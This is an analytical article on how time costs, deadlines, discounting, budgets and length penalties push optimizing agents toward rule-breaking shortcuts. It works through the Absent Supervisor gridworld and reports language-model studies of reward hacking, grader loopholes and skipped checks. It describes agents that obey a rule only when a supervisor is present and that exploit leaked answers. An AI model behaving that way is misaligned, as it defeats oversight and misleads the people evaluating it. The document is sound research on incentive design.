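# How time and action costs push optimizing agents toward rule-breaking shortcuts

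## The choice between a slow permitted route and a fast forbidden one

A rule-breaking shortcut saves steps or time on a task by breaking a rule. For example, a delivery driver might run a red light, or a software agent might skip a required security check to finish sooner. Economists who study deterrence ask when people find such violations worthwhile. The same question arises for artificial agents, because many of them learn by maximizing a numerical score, and designers often lower that score as time passes. When following a rule makes a task take longer, this time penalty gives the agent a reason to break the rule.

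### Rewards, episodes and step costs

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action, and receives a number called the reward, which is set by a formula called the reward function. Many tasks come in episodes, which are attempts such as one trip through a maze, after which everything resets to a starting position. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. An agent that maximizes total reward looks for the policy, or way of choosing actions, with the highest average return.

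If the only reward in a maze is at the exit, an agent that wanders for ninety steps before leaving gets as much reward as one that walks straight out. To encourage speed, designers commonly add a step cost, *c* (also called a step penalty or living cost), which is the amount of reward the agent loses for each action or unit of time, whatever it does. The computer scientist Brad Knox points out in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that if the agent loses 1 per step until it reaches the goal and receives nothing else, its return is the negative of the time taken. Maximizing reward is then the same as minimizing time.

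Rewarding the agent for progress, instead of penalizing each step, can go badly wrong. In one of Knox's examples, the agent earns 1 for every move towards the goal and 0 for any other move. It can step forward and back indefinitely, earning 1 on every second move, whereas reaching the goal would end the episode and stop the rewards. A penalty above 0.5 per step would make the loop's net reward negative.

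A step cost has to be large enough to discourage unwanted behavior, and sometimes no value works. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test environments built at the AI company DeepMind, most with a step cost of 1. In one, a boat gets a reward of 3 each time it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. Moving on and off a single arrow tile nets 1 every two steps, the same rate as going around the track as intended, so a higher step cost would reduce both equally.

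Knox also notes that adding the same constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged if all possible courses of action last equally long, but can change it in tasks that end at a goal, where their lengths differ. A step cost is such a constant, so it affects the agent's choice only through differences in length. It favours a shorter route equally whether the route is shorter because it crosses a forbidden area or because the agent planned it well.

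### When the shortcut pays

A rule here is anything that prohibits some actions. The doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), which studies agents that follow norms, distinguishes legal norms such as traffic laws, social norms such as queuing, and ethical norms such as fairness in automated decisions. A common way to make a learning agent respect any of these norms is to penalize it for prohibited actions.

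A permitted route completes the task without breaking any rule, while the shortcut breaks a rule to finish in *k* fewer steps. If someone detects the violation, the agent loses an additional amount of reward *F*, called the sanction. The size of *F* is the sanction's severity, the probability *p* that a violation is detected and sanctioned is its certainty, and the product *pF* is the expected sanction.

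Let the permitted route take *n* steps and let completing the task earn *G*. The returns are then:

- permitted route: *G* − *cn*
- shortcut, without a sanction: *G* − *c*(*n* − *k*)
- shortcut, with a sanction: *G* − *c*(*n* − *k*) − *F*

On average the shortcut earns *G* − *c*(*n* − *k*) − *pF*. Subtracting the return of the permitted route leaves *ck* − *pF*, so the shortcut pays when

*ck* > *pF*

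The left side is the value of the steps saved, and the right side is the expected sanction. Dividing by *F* gives the break-even certainty, *ck*/*F*. The agent does better by breaking the rule only when the certainty of the sanction is below this value.

The reward for finishing, *G*, has dropped out because the agent collects it on either route. A larger *G* therefore neither encourages nor discourages the shortcut, at least while both routes are sure to succeed. As Knox notes, multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policies unchanged, so the sanction matters only through the ratio of *F* to *c*, which is the sanction measured in steps. A sanction of 30 is equivalent to thirty steps for an agent that loses 1 per step, but only three for an agent that loses 10.

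The condition holds under assumptions that real agents and real tasks often violate:

- The agent is risk-neutral. A 10% chance of losing 100 weighs exactly as much with it as a certain loss of 10.
- It knows the odds and the stakes. An agent that is still learning, or that misreads the situation, may act on the wrong *p* or *F*.
- Every step costs the same. Deadlines and discounting (counting later rewards for less) both break this assumption.
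- The sanction lands in full. Under limited liability, the condition of an agent that cannot lose more than it has left, part of a large sanction does not count.
- The violation matters to the agent only through the sanction. An agent with an aversion to breaking rules, or one that must obey a fixed limit on violations, faces a different problem.

### The Absent Supervisor gridworld

The condition is easy to check by hand in Absent Supervisor, one of the gridworlds that Leike and colleagues published. A gridworld is a board of cells on which the agent moves one cell at a time. In this one, a corridor runs around a square block of wall. The agent starts in the top left corner, and the goal is in the bottom left corner. Three moves straight down reach the goal, but the second lands on a yellow punishment tile. Going around the other three sides of the block takes nine moves and avoids the tile.

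In the published source code of DeepMind's *ai_safety_gridworlds*, reaching the goal adds 50 to the agent's reward, each move subtracts 1, and stepping on the yellow tile subtracts 30 if a supervisor is present. At the start of each episode, there is a 50% chance that the environment includes a supervisor.

Leike and colleagues scored the agent with the reward function just described and with a separate performance function, which the agent never observes. The performance function deducts the 30 for the yellow tile in every episode, with or without a supervisor, because the designers want the agent always to take the long route.

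| Route | Moves | Return, supervisor absent | Return, supervisor present | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted route | 9 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Shortcut | 3 | 47 | 17 | 17 |

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026), which uses the environment with language models, gives the same totals for the permitted route and the unpunished shortcut.

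The agent's choice depends heavily on whether it can tell if the supervisor is there. If it cannot, it has to weigh the steps saved against the chance of a sanction. The shortcut saves six steps, each of which would reduce the reward by 1, and the sanction is 30, so the two routes break even when the probability of a sanction is 6/30, or 20%. The coin flip makes the actual probability 50%. The shortcut then earns 47 − 15 = 32 on average, against 41 for the permitted route, so an agent that maximizes reward complies in every episode, including the half in which nobody is watching. The supervisor could be absent from up to four out of five episodes before the shortcut had the higher average reward.

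If the agent can see whether the supervisor is present, as it can in the original environment, the 50% no longer enters into its decision, because it knows in each episode whether the certainty is 1 or 0. When the supervisor is present, the shortcut earns 17 and the agent goes round. When the supervisor is absent, the shortcut earns 47 and the agent takes it. Raising the sanction from 30 to 3,000 would change nothing in those episodes, since *pF* is zero whatever *F* is. The agent's best policy is therefore to comply only when watched. Constant compliance would earn 41. The best policy returns an average of 44, three more, but its hidden performance averages 29, twelve less.

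This is a simple case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured objective without doing what its designers intended. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, object that the term unfairly blames the agent, which has correctly optimized a flawed objective. The arithmetic supports their objection here, because the agent's reward does not distinguish an unwatched shortcut from an efficient one.

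Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on the environment for a million steps per run. Both learned to take the short path when the supervisor was absent. The researchers had expected this, because neither algorithm has any mechanism for pursuing an objective other than the reward it receives. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what more elaborate agents will do, but it confirms that ordinary trial-and-error learning is enough to produce this behavior. By contrast, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) found that the language models it tested preferred the shorter path whether or not the supervisor was present.

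The environment models the worry that a capable agent could learn to behave well only when it recognizes a test, since tests usually look different from real use. Leike and colleagues compare this to the diesel emissions scandal, in which some car models behaved differently when they detected an emissions test. They mention random inspections by a supervisor as one remedy, because the agent would then always have reason to act as if it were observed. In terms of the condition, such inspections would move the agent from the visible case to the hidden one, where any inspection rate above 20% is enough.

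### Raising the step cost

The 20% figure is for a step cost of 1. For any step cost *c*, the break-even certainty in this gridworld is 6*c*/30, or *c*/5. The next table varies the step cost while keeping the goal, the map and the sanction fixed.

| Step cost | Permitted route | Shortcut, unpunished | Shortcut, punished | Break-even certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 47 | 17 | 20% |
| 2.5 | 27.5 | 42.5 | 12.5 | 50% |
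| 5 | 5 | 35 | 5 | 100% |
| 6 | −4 | 32 | 2 | none |

At a step cost of 2.5, the expected sanction from a hidden supervisor who is present half the time equals the gain from the shortcut. At higher step costs, that supervisor no longer deters the agent, and above 5, even certain punishment fails to. With a step cost of 6, an agent that takes the shortcut and receives the full sanction every time still ends up with 2, while an agent that obeys the rule ends up with −4.

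Lengthening the permitted route has the same effect as raising the step cost. At the original step cost of 1, even guaranteed punishment would fail to deter the agent if the permitted route were more than thirty steps longer than the shortcut. A designer who raises the step cost to get faster work, or adds a safety procedure that lengthens the permitted route, therefore weakens the deterrent effect of every existing sanction.

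Published reward functions suggest that designers do not always keep the penalties for delay and for violations in proportion. Knox's slides reproduce several from research on self-driving cars. One subtracts 0.01 per step and 10 for a collision, so a collision carries the same penalty as a thousand steps of delay. Another subtracts 10 for running a red light and 50 for running out of time, so the penalty for lateness is five times the penalty for the violation.

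Knox and colleagues examined such functions systematically, using a method that generalizes the break-even certainty. They take an outcome that the agent can have for sure and a gamble between a better and a worse one, and calculate the odds at which the reward function rates the two options equally. They compare those odds with the risks that people accept. For the gridworld with a hidden supervisor, the sure outcome is worth 41 and the gamble yields either 47 or 17, so the break-even chance of punishment is again 20%.

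The cars could stay parked, a sure outcome, or gamble on a trip that would either succeed or end in a crash halfway. Of nine reward functions that allowed the comparison, seven gave a higher return to the drive that crashed than to staying parked. For the gamble to beat staying parked, none of the nine required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, though one was for a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply. These figures apply only loosely to shortcuts, because a parked car never completes its task and a crash is more than a broken rule. But they suggest a general cause, which is tuning by trial and error. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the weights in their reward functions until the trained car drove acceptably. That procedure can produce a workable policy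 without anyone calculating which violations the penalties would make worthwhile.

### Four ways to reverse the inequality

The shortcut is attractive when *ck* > *pF*, so there are four ways to discourage it, one for each variable. One is to raise *F*. If a hidden supervisor in the gridworld were present in only 10% of episodes, any sanction above 60 would still deter the agent. Another is to raise *p*, by inspecting more often or by keeping the timing of inspections secret from the agent. With the original sanction of 30, *p* would have to stay above 20% in every situation the agent can tell apart.

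Another approach is to make the rule a constraint, a limit on violations that the agent must satisfy, instead of a sanction that it can weigh against reward. An agent constrained never to enter the yellow tile would look for the best route among those that avoid it, even though crossing the tile would save six steps. The designer still has to get the agent to satisfy the constraint when no supervisor is there to check.

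The remaining option is to lower *ck*, the gain itself. This means reducing pressure, which is anything during a task that makes compliance more burdensome or failure worse, such as a deadline, a shrinking budget or repeated failure. In the gridworld, halving the step cost would lower the break-even certainty to 10%. Opening a passage straight down through the block of wall would cut the permitted route from nine steps to five. The shortcut would then save only two steps, and the break-even certainty would fall to 2/30, or about 7%. Removing the step cost would eliminate the gain, but it would also bring back the dawdling that the step cost was meant to prevent, because the agent would earn 50 whether it reached the goal in nine steps or ninety-nine.

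## How step costs, deadlines and budgets change the incentive

Besides adding a step cost, a designer can put an agent under time pressure by ending the episode after a fixed number of steps, counting later rewards for less, or giving the agent a limited budget that runs down as it acts. All of these can make a slow permitted route less attractive, but the gain from a shortcut grows differently under each, and some also weaken the sanction.

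### Step costs

Under a step cost, the gain from a shortcut is *ck*, so doubling the cost doubles the gain. But the agent keeps following the rule until the gain exceeds the expected sanction, then switches abruptly to the shortcut.

An example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* has several such switches. A robot moves around a board of three rows and four columns, with a wall in the second square of the middle row. In the version in Gao's (2021) lecture notes, *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, the robot starts in the top left corner. The bottom right corner is an exit worth 1, and the square directly above it is an exit worth −1. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. If the robot bumps into a wall, it stays where it is.

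Gao gives the best policy at several levels of the step cost. The list leaves gaps, in which other policies are best.

| Step cost | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below 0 (each step earns a reward) | Avoid both exits and never leave |
| 0 to 0.0221 | Take no risk of slipping into the bad exit, even if that means bumping into a wall many times |
| 0.04 | Take the long way round, with a small remaining risk |
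| 0.0850 to 0.4278 | Take the shortest route to the good exit, even past the bad one |
| Above 1.6284 | Head for the nearest exit, even if it is the bad one |

The loss from falling into the bad exit works like a sanction that arrives with some probability, although falling in breaks no rule. A robot in the third square of the top row can reach the good exit in three moves by passing right beside the bad one, or in seven by going back around the wall. At a step cost of 0.04, the four moves saved are worth 0.16. But the short way carries roughly a 10% risk of slipping into the bad exit and getting −1 instead of 1, an expected loss of about 0.2. The detour is slightly better. Gao calculates that setting off on it is worth 0.651 on average, against 0.632 for the short way.

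By this rough estimate, the short way becomes better at a step cost of 0.05, though solving the grid exactly gives about 0.045. A designer who tested the robot at 0.04 would see it act carefully and have no sign that a slightly higher step cost would send it past the bad exit.

At the other extreme, steps cost so much that the robot takes the bad exit, which is four moves from the start, instead of the good exit, which is five. If every move went as intended, this would happen once a step cost more than 2, the difference in value between the exits. Slips lower that threshold because they lengthen both routes and make the robot less likely to reach the good exit.

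### Why some extra rewards do not change the best policy

Step costs are a form of reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to those for the task itself in order to guide the agent. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions leave the best policy as it was. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds to each move from *s* to *s′* the reward

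*γ*Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

Here *γ* is the discount factor, which equals 1 if later rewards count in full. In that case the additions along a route sum to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, so every route between the same two points collects the same total addition, however long it is. The agent in Knox's example that stepped back and forth to collect progress rewards would earn nothing, because each step back would subtract the reward that the step forward had added. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to additions that do not have this form.

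Step costs add up when an agent walks in a circle, whereas rewards based on a potential would sum to zero over the loop. The exception is a discounted task that never ends. There, giving every state the same potential, *c*/(1 − *γ*), subtracts exactly *c* on every step, so a step cost leaves the best policy unchanged. In tasks that end, the agent can avoid further step costs by finishing sooner, and a shortcut is valuable because it lets the agent do so.

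Ng and colleagues also proved that any reward change that is not potential-based, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, makes a worse policy optimal in at least some environments. A step cost can still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular task, as in the Absent Supervisor gridworld with a hidden supervisor, where a step cost of 1 leaves the permitted route optimal. But there is no general guarantee, so a designer who uses a step cost has to check the numbers for each task.

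Suppose the designer of that gridworld replaced the step cost with a potential that rises by 1 for each move nearer to the goal along the permitted route. Any journey from start to goal would then earn a bonus of 9. The permitted route and the unpunished shortcut would both return 59, and the punished shortcut would return 29. Saving six steps would gain the agent nothing, so any sanction with any chance of being applied would deter it. However, the potential only helps a learning agent find the goal, and the agent has no reason to hurry, just as when there is no step cost at all.

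### Deadlines

A deadline does nothing while the permitted route fits inside it. Once that route no longer fits, the gain from the shortcut jumps.

Suppose Absent Supervisor ended every episode after eight steps. The permitted route takes nine, so an agent that follows it loses one point per step, never reaches the goal and finishes with −8. The shortcut still takes three steps and earns 47 points without the sanction or 17 with it. An agent that breaks the rule and receives the sanction every time would then score 25 points more than one that complies.

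| Step limit | Permitted route | Shortcut, unpunished | Gain | Break-even certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 41 | 47 | 6 | 20% |
| 8 | −8 | 47 | 55 | none |
| 3 | −3 | 47 | 50 | none |

With a deadline of *D* steps that only the shortcut can meet, the gain is

*G* + *c*(*D* − (*n* − *k*))

When both routes were sure to succeed, the reward for finishing, *G*, canceled out. With the deadline, no permitted route can finish in time, so *G* makes up most of the gain from breaking the rule. If a hidden supervisor is present half the time, the sanction must exceed 110 to deter the agent, compared with 12 when there is no deadline. An agent deterred this way would obey the rule but fail the task.

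The jump is less abrupt when the length of the permitted route is uncertain. Suppose the route has a 10% chance of overrunning, and an agent that overruns incurs nine step costs and gets no reward. The average return from complying falls from 41 to 36, so the gain from the shortcut rises from 6 to 11 and the break-even certainty from 20% to about 37%. When the permitted route might run late, a larger reward for success makes the shortcut more tempting. If the goal were worth 500 instead of 50, the same 10% risk would raise the gain to 56, and the sanction of 30 would not deter the shortcut even if it were certain.

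A penalty for lateness has the same effect as losing the reward. In the driving example from Knox's slides, the penalty is 50 for arriving late and 10 for running a red light. A car that can arrive on time only by running one red light therefore scores 40 higher if it does, even if the red-light penalty is certain.

Deadlines also make the incentive depend on what has already happened. An agent with a limit of twelve steps starts with three to spare. If it takes a wrong turn and is back at the start with eight steps left, its gain from the shortcut rises from 6 to 55, although the rule, the sanction and the map haven't changed. Tests in which nothing delays the agent would miss this effect.

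### Discounting

Many reinforcement learning agents discount future rewards, multiplying a reward by the factor *γ* for every step of waiting. Gao gives two reasons for this. People prefer to get the same reward sooner, and the future may not arrive. A factor of 0.9 can represent a 10% chance of not reaching the next state, which is equivalent to a deadline that might fall at any step.

Take Absent Supervisor again, with a discount factor of 0.9 in place of the step cost. A goal worth 50 is worth 50 × 0.9⁹, or about 19.4, to an agent that is nine steps away from it, and about 36.5 to an agent three steps away. The shortcut therefore gains about 17.1, almost three times what it gained from the step cost. In general, the gain is

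*G*(*γ*ⁿ⁻ᵏ − *γ*ⁿ)

As with deadlines, the gain depends on the goal reward *G*, and doubling *G* doubles the gain. The gain also depends heavily on the discount factor, and at 0.99 the same shortcut gains only about 2.8.

Discounting also shrinks the sanction. The yellow tile is two moves from the start, so at a factor of 0.9 its penalty of 30 counts for 24.3 when the agent chooses its route. The shortcut gains the agent 17.1, so the break-even probability of punishment is 17.1/24.3, or about 70%. A hidden supervisor who is present half the time therefore no longer deters the agent. If the sanction arrived at the sixth step or later, it would be worth less than the gain, and even certain punishment would not deter it. At the twentieth step the sanction would count for about 3.6. When training runs in separate episodes, a sanction imposed after an episode ends does not affect the agent unless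 the designer adds it to that episode's reward.

With a step cost, a shortcut gains the agent the same amount wherever it is, but under discounting the gain also depends on the distance to the goal. If both routes were twenty steps longer, with the yellow tile still two moves from the start, the shortcut would gain the agent only about 2.1, and the break-even certainty would fall to around 9%. A discounting agent therefore has the most reason to break a rule when the goal is close and the sanction is far off.

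### Budgets and limited liability

Some agents can act only while they have resources left. For example, a trading program stops when its money runs out, and a chatbot's conversation ends when the user loses patience. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how such a limit affects an agent whose only goal is to maximize total reward.

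In their model, the agent has a budget *b* and chooses one action per round. The action leads to an outcome with reward *R*, which the agent adds to its budget. If a loss is larger than the budget, the budget drops to zero and the process stops. The reward that the agent actually experiences is therefore clipped:

max(−*b*, *R*)

If an agent has 10 left in its budget and causes a loss of 100, it loses only 10, which is known as limited liability. Whoever deployed the agent may have to bear the other 90.

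The budget pushes the agent both toward risk and toward caution. Jarne Ornia and colleagues separate these effects by splitting the value of an action into two terms. The first is the average clipped reward in the current round, which makes risky actions look better because clipping removes the worst part of large losses. The second is the value of all later rounds, which favors caution because the agent can collect it only if its budget stays above zero.

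Their running example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. The user may end up very dissatisfied (−100), dissatisfied (−20), neutral (1) or satisfied (10). The assistant can ask for more detail, which always leaves the user neutral, or give either a moderate or an extremely detailed answer. The moderate answer satisfies the user 90% of the time and otherwise leaves them dissatisfied. The extremely detailed one satisfies them 95% of the time and otherwise leaves them very dissatisfied.

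| Action | Average reward | Average clipped reward, budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 4.5 | 9 |

Without a budget, the moderate answer averages 7 and the extreme answer 4.5, so the moderate answer is best. With one round to go, a budget of 10 caps losses of 20 and 100 at 10. The moderate answer's average rises to 8 and the extreme answer's to 9, so the assistant picks the extreme answer, even though the answers and the user's reactions haven't changed. In a single round, the extreme answer stays ahead until the budget passes 50.

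More rounds change the result because the assistant can then lose future rewards. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent with a large enough budget chooses the action with the highest average reward, and that the budget it needs for this shrinks as the end approaches. When an agent has a small budget and a long time to go, survival tends to dominate and it plays safe, but near the end it gambles.

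Under their rules, an agent in Absent Supervisor would start with a budget. The step cost of 1 and the sanction of 30 would both come out of that budget, and the episode would end when the budget reached zero.

| Starting budget | Permitted route | Shortcut, unpunished | Shortcut, punished | Break-even certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41 | 47 | 17 | 20% |
| 10 | 41 | 47 | −10 | about 11% |
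| 8 | −8 | 47 | −8 | 100% |

A budget of 100 covers everything, so the agent behaves as it would without a budget limit. A budget of 10 covers the permitted route, but the sanction would use it up before the agent reached the goal. The agent would lose only 10 instead of 30, but it would also lose the chance to earn 50. This makes it more cautious, and a certainty of about 11% is enough to deter it.

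With a budget of 8, which is too small for the permitted route, the agent will lose everything if it complies. The shortcut might succeed, and the agent can lose no more by trying it. The shortcut is therefore better whenever the chance of being sanctioned is below 100%, and raising the sanction from 30 to 3,000 would make no difference.

A severe sanction can therefore deter an agent that has good prospects, even if its current budget is small, but it does little to deter one that is about to fail anyway. For the same reason, Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that raising the penalty for a bad outcome is not an effective way to prevent it in these settings. In the last round of the assistant example, changing the −100 for a very dissatisfied user to −1,000 would have no effect, because the assistant with a budget of 10 would still lose 10.

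Raising the reward for an alternative that cannot lead to the bad outcome does work. A bonus of more than 8 for leaving the user neutral would make asking for more detail the best choice in the last round. The method requires such an alternative, and in this example the assistant would ask a question even though a moderate answer would serve the user better on average. Jarne Ornia and colleagues also suggest making the agent plan over a longer horizon, so that it has more future rewards to lose.

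Researchers tested five language models on a related problem. A player starts with $1 and chooses between two coins in each round. The silver coin always pays $1. The golden coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, so its average payoff is zero. In a three-round game, starting with the golden coin is still better, because a loss takes only the player's $1. The average final wealth is $6.88, compared with $6.50 when starting with the silver coin. In a ten-round game, starting with the silver coin is better.

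All five models chose the silver coin in the long game. In the short game, the three reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, chose the golden coin when allowed to think at length and the silver coin when told to think as little as possible. The two models without such reasoning also chose silver. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present these results as illustrations rather than statistics, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The results suggest that an agent has to reason well enough to notice its limited liability before it can exploit it.

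The theory assumes a single resource and an agent that knows all the probabilities and optimizes perfectly. An agent that does not track its budget, or that misjudges how close it is to failure, may not gamble or play safe when the theory predicts it will.

### Length penalties for reasoning models

Time costs matter a lot in practice when developers train reasoning models. These models write out a chain of thought before answering, and every token (a word or piece of a word) takes time and computing power. Developers therefore often reduce the reward for longer responses during reinforcement learning. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) compares eleven reward functions of this kind, which are variations on a few basic designs. In the table below, *S* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *L* is the length of the response, and *λ*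 sets the strength of the penalty.

| Design | Reward | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | *S* − *λL* | Every token costs the same, as with a step cost |
| Correct answers only | 1 − *λL* if correct, 0 if wrong | Only successful answers pay for their length |
| Target length | *S* − *λ* × (distance from the target) | Too short costs as much as too long |
| Soft cut-off | *S* up to a set length, then falling to *S* − 1 at the maximum | Length is free until a deadline approaches |

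*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a harsher cut-off, which gives a reward of −1 to any response over the maximum length because it treats running over as a more severe failure than a wrong answer. Under that rule, a model near the limit does better to guess than to finish its work and run over.

A linear penalty can also give worse answers a higher reward. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a test with *λ* = 0.005 on a language model with about a billion parameters. With this penalty, adding two tokens to the average response lowers the average reward as much as losing one percentage point of accuracy. After 50 training steps, the average response to a set of school mathematics problems had shrunk from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. Yet the average reward, *S* − *λL*, had risen from about 0.15 to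 0.21.

Applying a length penalty only to correct answers removes the reward for being brief and wrong, but not the trade-off between brevity and accuracy. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) notes that simply combining a length penalty of this kind with a reward for correctness often worsens performance. It attributes this partly to penalties that don't adjust for a question's difficulty.

Short reasoning matters here if the model skips checks it should have made, or if exploiting a flaw in the grading takes fewer tokens than solving the problem. Short reasoning does not break a rule by itself.

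The best figures on skipped checks come from Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*. They multiplied the length penalty by the share of attempts at a question that the model got right, so easy questions carried a higher penalty per token than hard ones. They then counted phrases associated with different kinds of reasoning before and after training. Overall length fell to 49% of its previous level. Verification phrases such as "check" and "confirm" fell to about a third, from 7.1 to 2.4 per response. Backtracking words such as "wait" fell from 34.9 to 13.3. Planning words fell by a somewhat smaller proportion, from 24 to 10.8.

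The penalty cut checking more than it cut overall text, but the model's accuracy barely changed. It fell from 81% to 80% on one set of mathematics problems and rose slightly on two harder sets. Most of the lost checks were probably unnecessary for getting the right answer. This is limited reassurance about rules, because a required check, such as asking for approval before deleting a file, may not improve the measured result, in which case a reward for correct answers would not preserve it. The study also covered only mathematics and measured checking by counting keywords, which is a crude method.

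*Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) found more reflection in wrong answers than in right ones, which suggests that models often reconsider needlessly. A penalty on length does not always reduce checking. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives an example in which a model trained for brevity reached the correct solution faster but spent so long reaffirming it that the whole response was longer. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) targets the penalty more precisely, putting most of it on the steps that contribute least to the answer. But a step that satisfies a rule without helping the answer would presumably still be penalized.

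*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) shows that cheating can take less reasoning than honest work. The researchers trained language models on mathematics and programming tasks with deliberate loopholes. In one version, the prompt contained the correct answer to a mathematics problem, disguised as the problem's identification number. In another, the grader accepted any negative number. The researchers then cut off the model's chain of thought at different points and made the model answer immediately. Models that had learned to use a loophole could earn the reward after a small part of their reasoning, whereas models that solved the tasks honestly needed nearly all of it.

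The length of the cheating models' reasoning usually changed during training much as it did in honest models, so length could not be used to tell them apart. Much of what the cheating models wrote was unnecessary for the answer, but the reward in these experiments was either 1 or 0, so the extra text did not lower it. A length penalty would in principle put honest models at a disadvantage, because they would have to cut reasoning they needed, while cheating models could cut the unnecessary text and keep their reward.

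The size of this effect should depend on the difficulty of the task. Suppose a model solves a problem honestly with probability *q*, and a loophole always succeeds and saves *m* tokens. Under a linear penalty, cheating gains

(1 − *q*) + *λm*

If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, the first term is 0.9, and the incentive to cheat is large regardless of the length penalty. At a 95% solve rate, the first term is only 0.05. With *λ* = 0.005 and 40 tokens saved, the second term then adds 0.2, which is most of the incentive. A length penalty therefore matters most on problems that the model would usually have solved honestly.

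Per-token penalties that rise with the success rate, like the one Xiang and colleagues used, are largest on the problems the model solves most often. They could also reinforce a loophole once the model has found it. If cheating makes every attempt pass, the measured success rate rises to 100% and the penalty per token reaches its maximum.

Models can learn shortcuts even without a length penalty. Wang and colleagues made their loophole more laborious by replacing the leaked answer with a calculation of one to three steps. The model took longer to learn to exploit it but eventually earned almost the full reward in every version. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model rewarded for matching the correct label cut its explanations from roughly 250 words to under 50 and went almost straight to the label. The researchers call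 this reward hacking, but they also adjusted the training algorithm to reduce a length-related bias, which may have contributed.

A length penalty can even prevent some gaming. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) reports that without the penalty, a model's answers grew rapidly because the reward favored longer responses, while its reasoning stayed about the same length. With the penalty, both grew at a moderate pace.

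No experiment published by late 2026 appears to isolate the effect of a length penalty on cheating. Researchers could use the setup of Wang and colleagues to train the same model on the same loopholes at several values of *λ*, then count the answers that fail once the loophole is gone. If the length penalty matters in the way the formula suggests, cheating should increase with *λ* mainly on the easier problems.

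## The view that sanctions should be large enough to outweigh the time saved

When an agent breaks a rule to save time, the most direct response is to take away more reward than the time was worth. The shortcut lowers the agent's expected reward once the sanction *F* exceeds *ck*/*p*, the value of the steps saved divided by the probability of detection. The argument for large sanctions is that a designer can almost always set *F* this high, and that doing so takes fewer resources than catching more violations.

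### Becker's argument for high fines

The economic version of this view comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an article that first appeared in 1968. The economist Gary Becker assumed that people commit an offense when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time in other ways. The number of offenses, *O*, therefore falls when either the probability of conviction, *p*, or the punishment, *f*, goes up. Becker then added up what offenses cost society:

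*L* = *D*(*O*) + *C*(*p*, *O*) + *bpfO*

*D* is the net harm from the offenses, *C* is the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the last term is the cost of punishing them. The coefficient *b* is society's loss for each dollar of punishment that an offender bears. It is above 1 for prison, because taxpayers pay for guards and buildings on top of what the prisoner suffers. It is about zero for a fine, because someone else receives the money.

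Detection is expensive. American governments spent over $3 billion on police and courts in 1965. So if offenders respond only to the expected punishment, *pf* (the probability of detection times the fine), society can save money by catching fewer of them and fining each one more. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) gives an example. A $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection and a $10,000 fine with a 10% chance both have an expected value of $1,000. They deter a risk-neutral offender equally, but the second requires much less enforcement. A $20,000 fine with a 5% chance would require even less, and the fine can keep rising this way until it reaches the most that the offender can pay.

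Becker argued that if offenders are risk-neutral, society's loss is smallest when the probability of conviction is arbitrarily close to zero and the fine is correspondingly enormous. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2011), in *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory*, quote another economist's summary of this result, "hang offenders with probability zero". They also show that the result holds under two theories of choice that fit experiments better than the standard one, including one in which people feel losses more strongly than gains.

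Becker had reservations about the extreme policy. Raising *f* can make convictions harder to obtain, because juries may refuse to convict if the penalty is very severe. The result also depends on offenders' attitudes to risk. But Becker thought the underlying logic explained why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished criminals harshly while catching few of them. More policing visibly costs money, while harsher sentences for the few who are caught seem to cost little.

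The argument is even stronger when the aim is compliance. Polinsky and Shavell consider someone who could prevent $1,000 of harm by taking a $700 precaution. With a 25% chance of detection, any fine above $2,800 makes the precaution worthwhile. A $10,000 fine would do no additional damage, because people can avoid it by taking the precaution, and if everyone does, nobody pays it. The precaution corresponds to the slow permitted route, and its $700 cost corresponds to *ck*.

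In the Absent Supervisor gridworld, where the shortcut saves six steps worth 1 each, the sanction has to exceed 600 if a hidden supervisor is present 1% of the time, and 6,000 at 0.1%. Raising the sanction is even easier than raising a fine, because the designer only has to change a number in the reward function, with no court involved and no money to collect.

### Why rewarding compliance can teach procrastination

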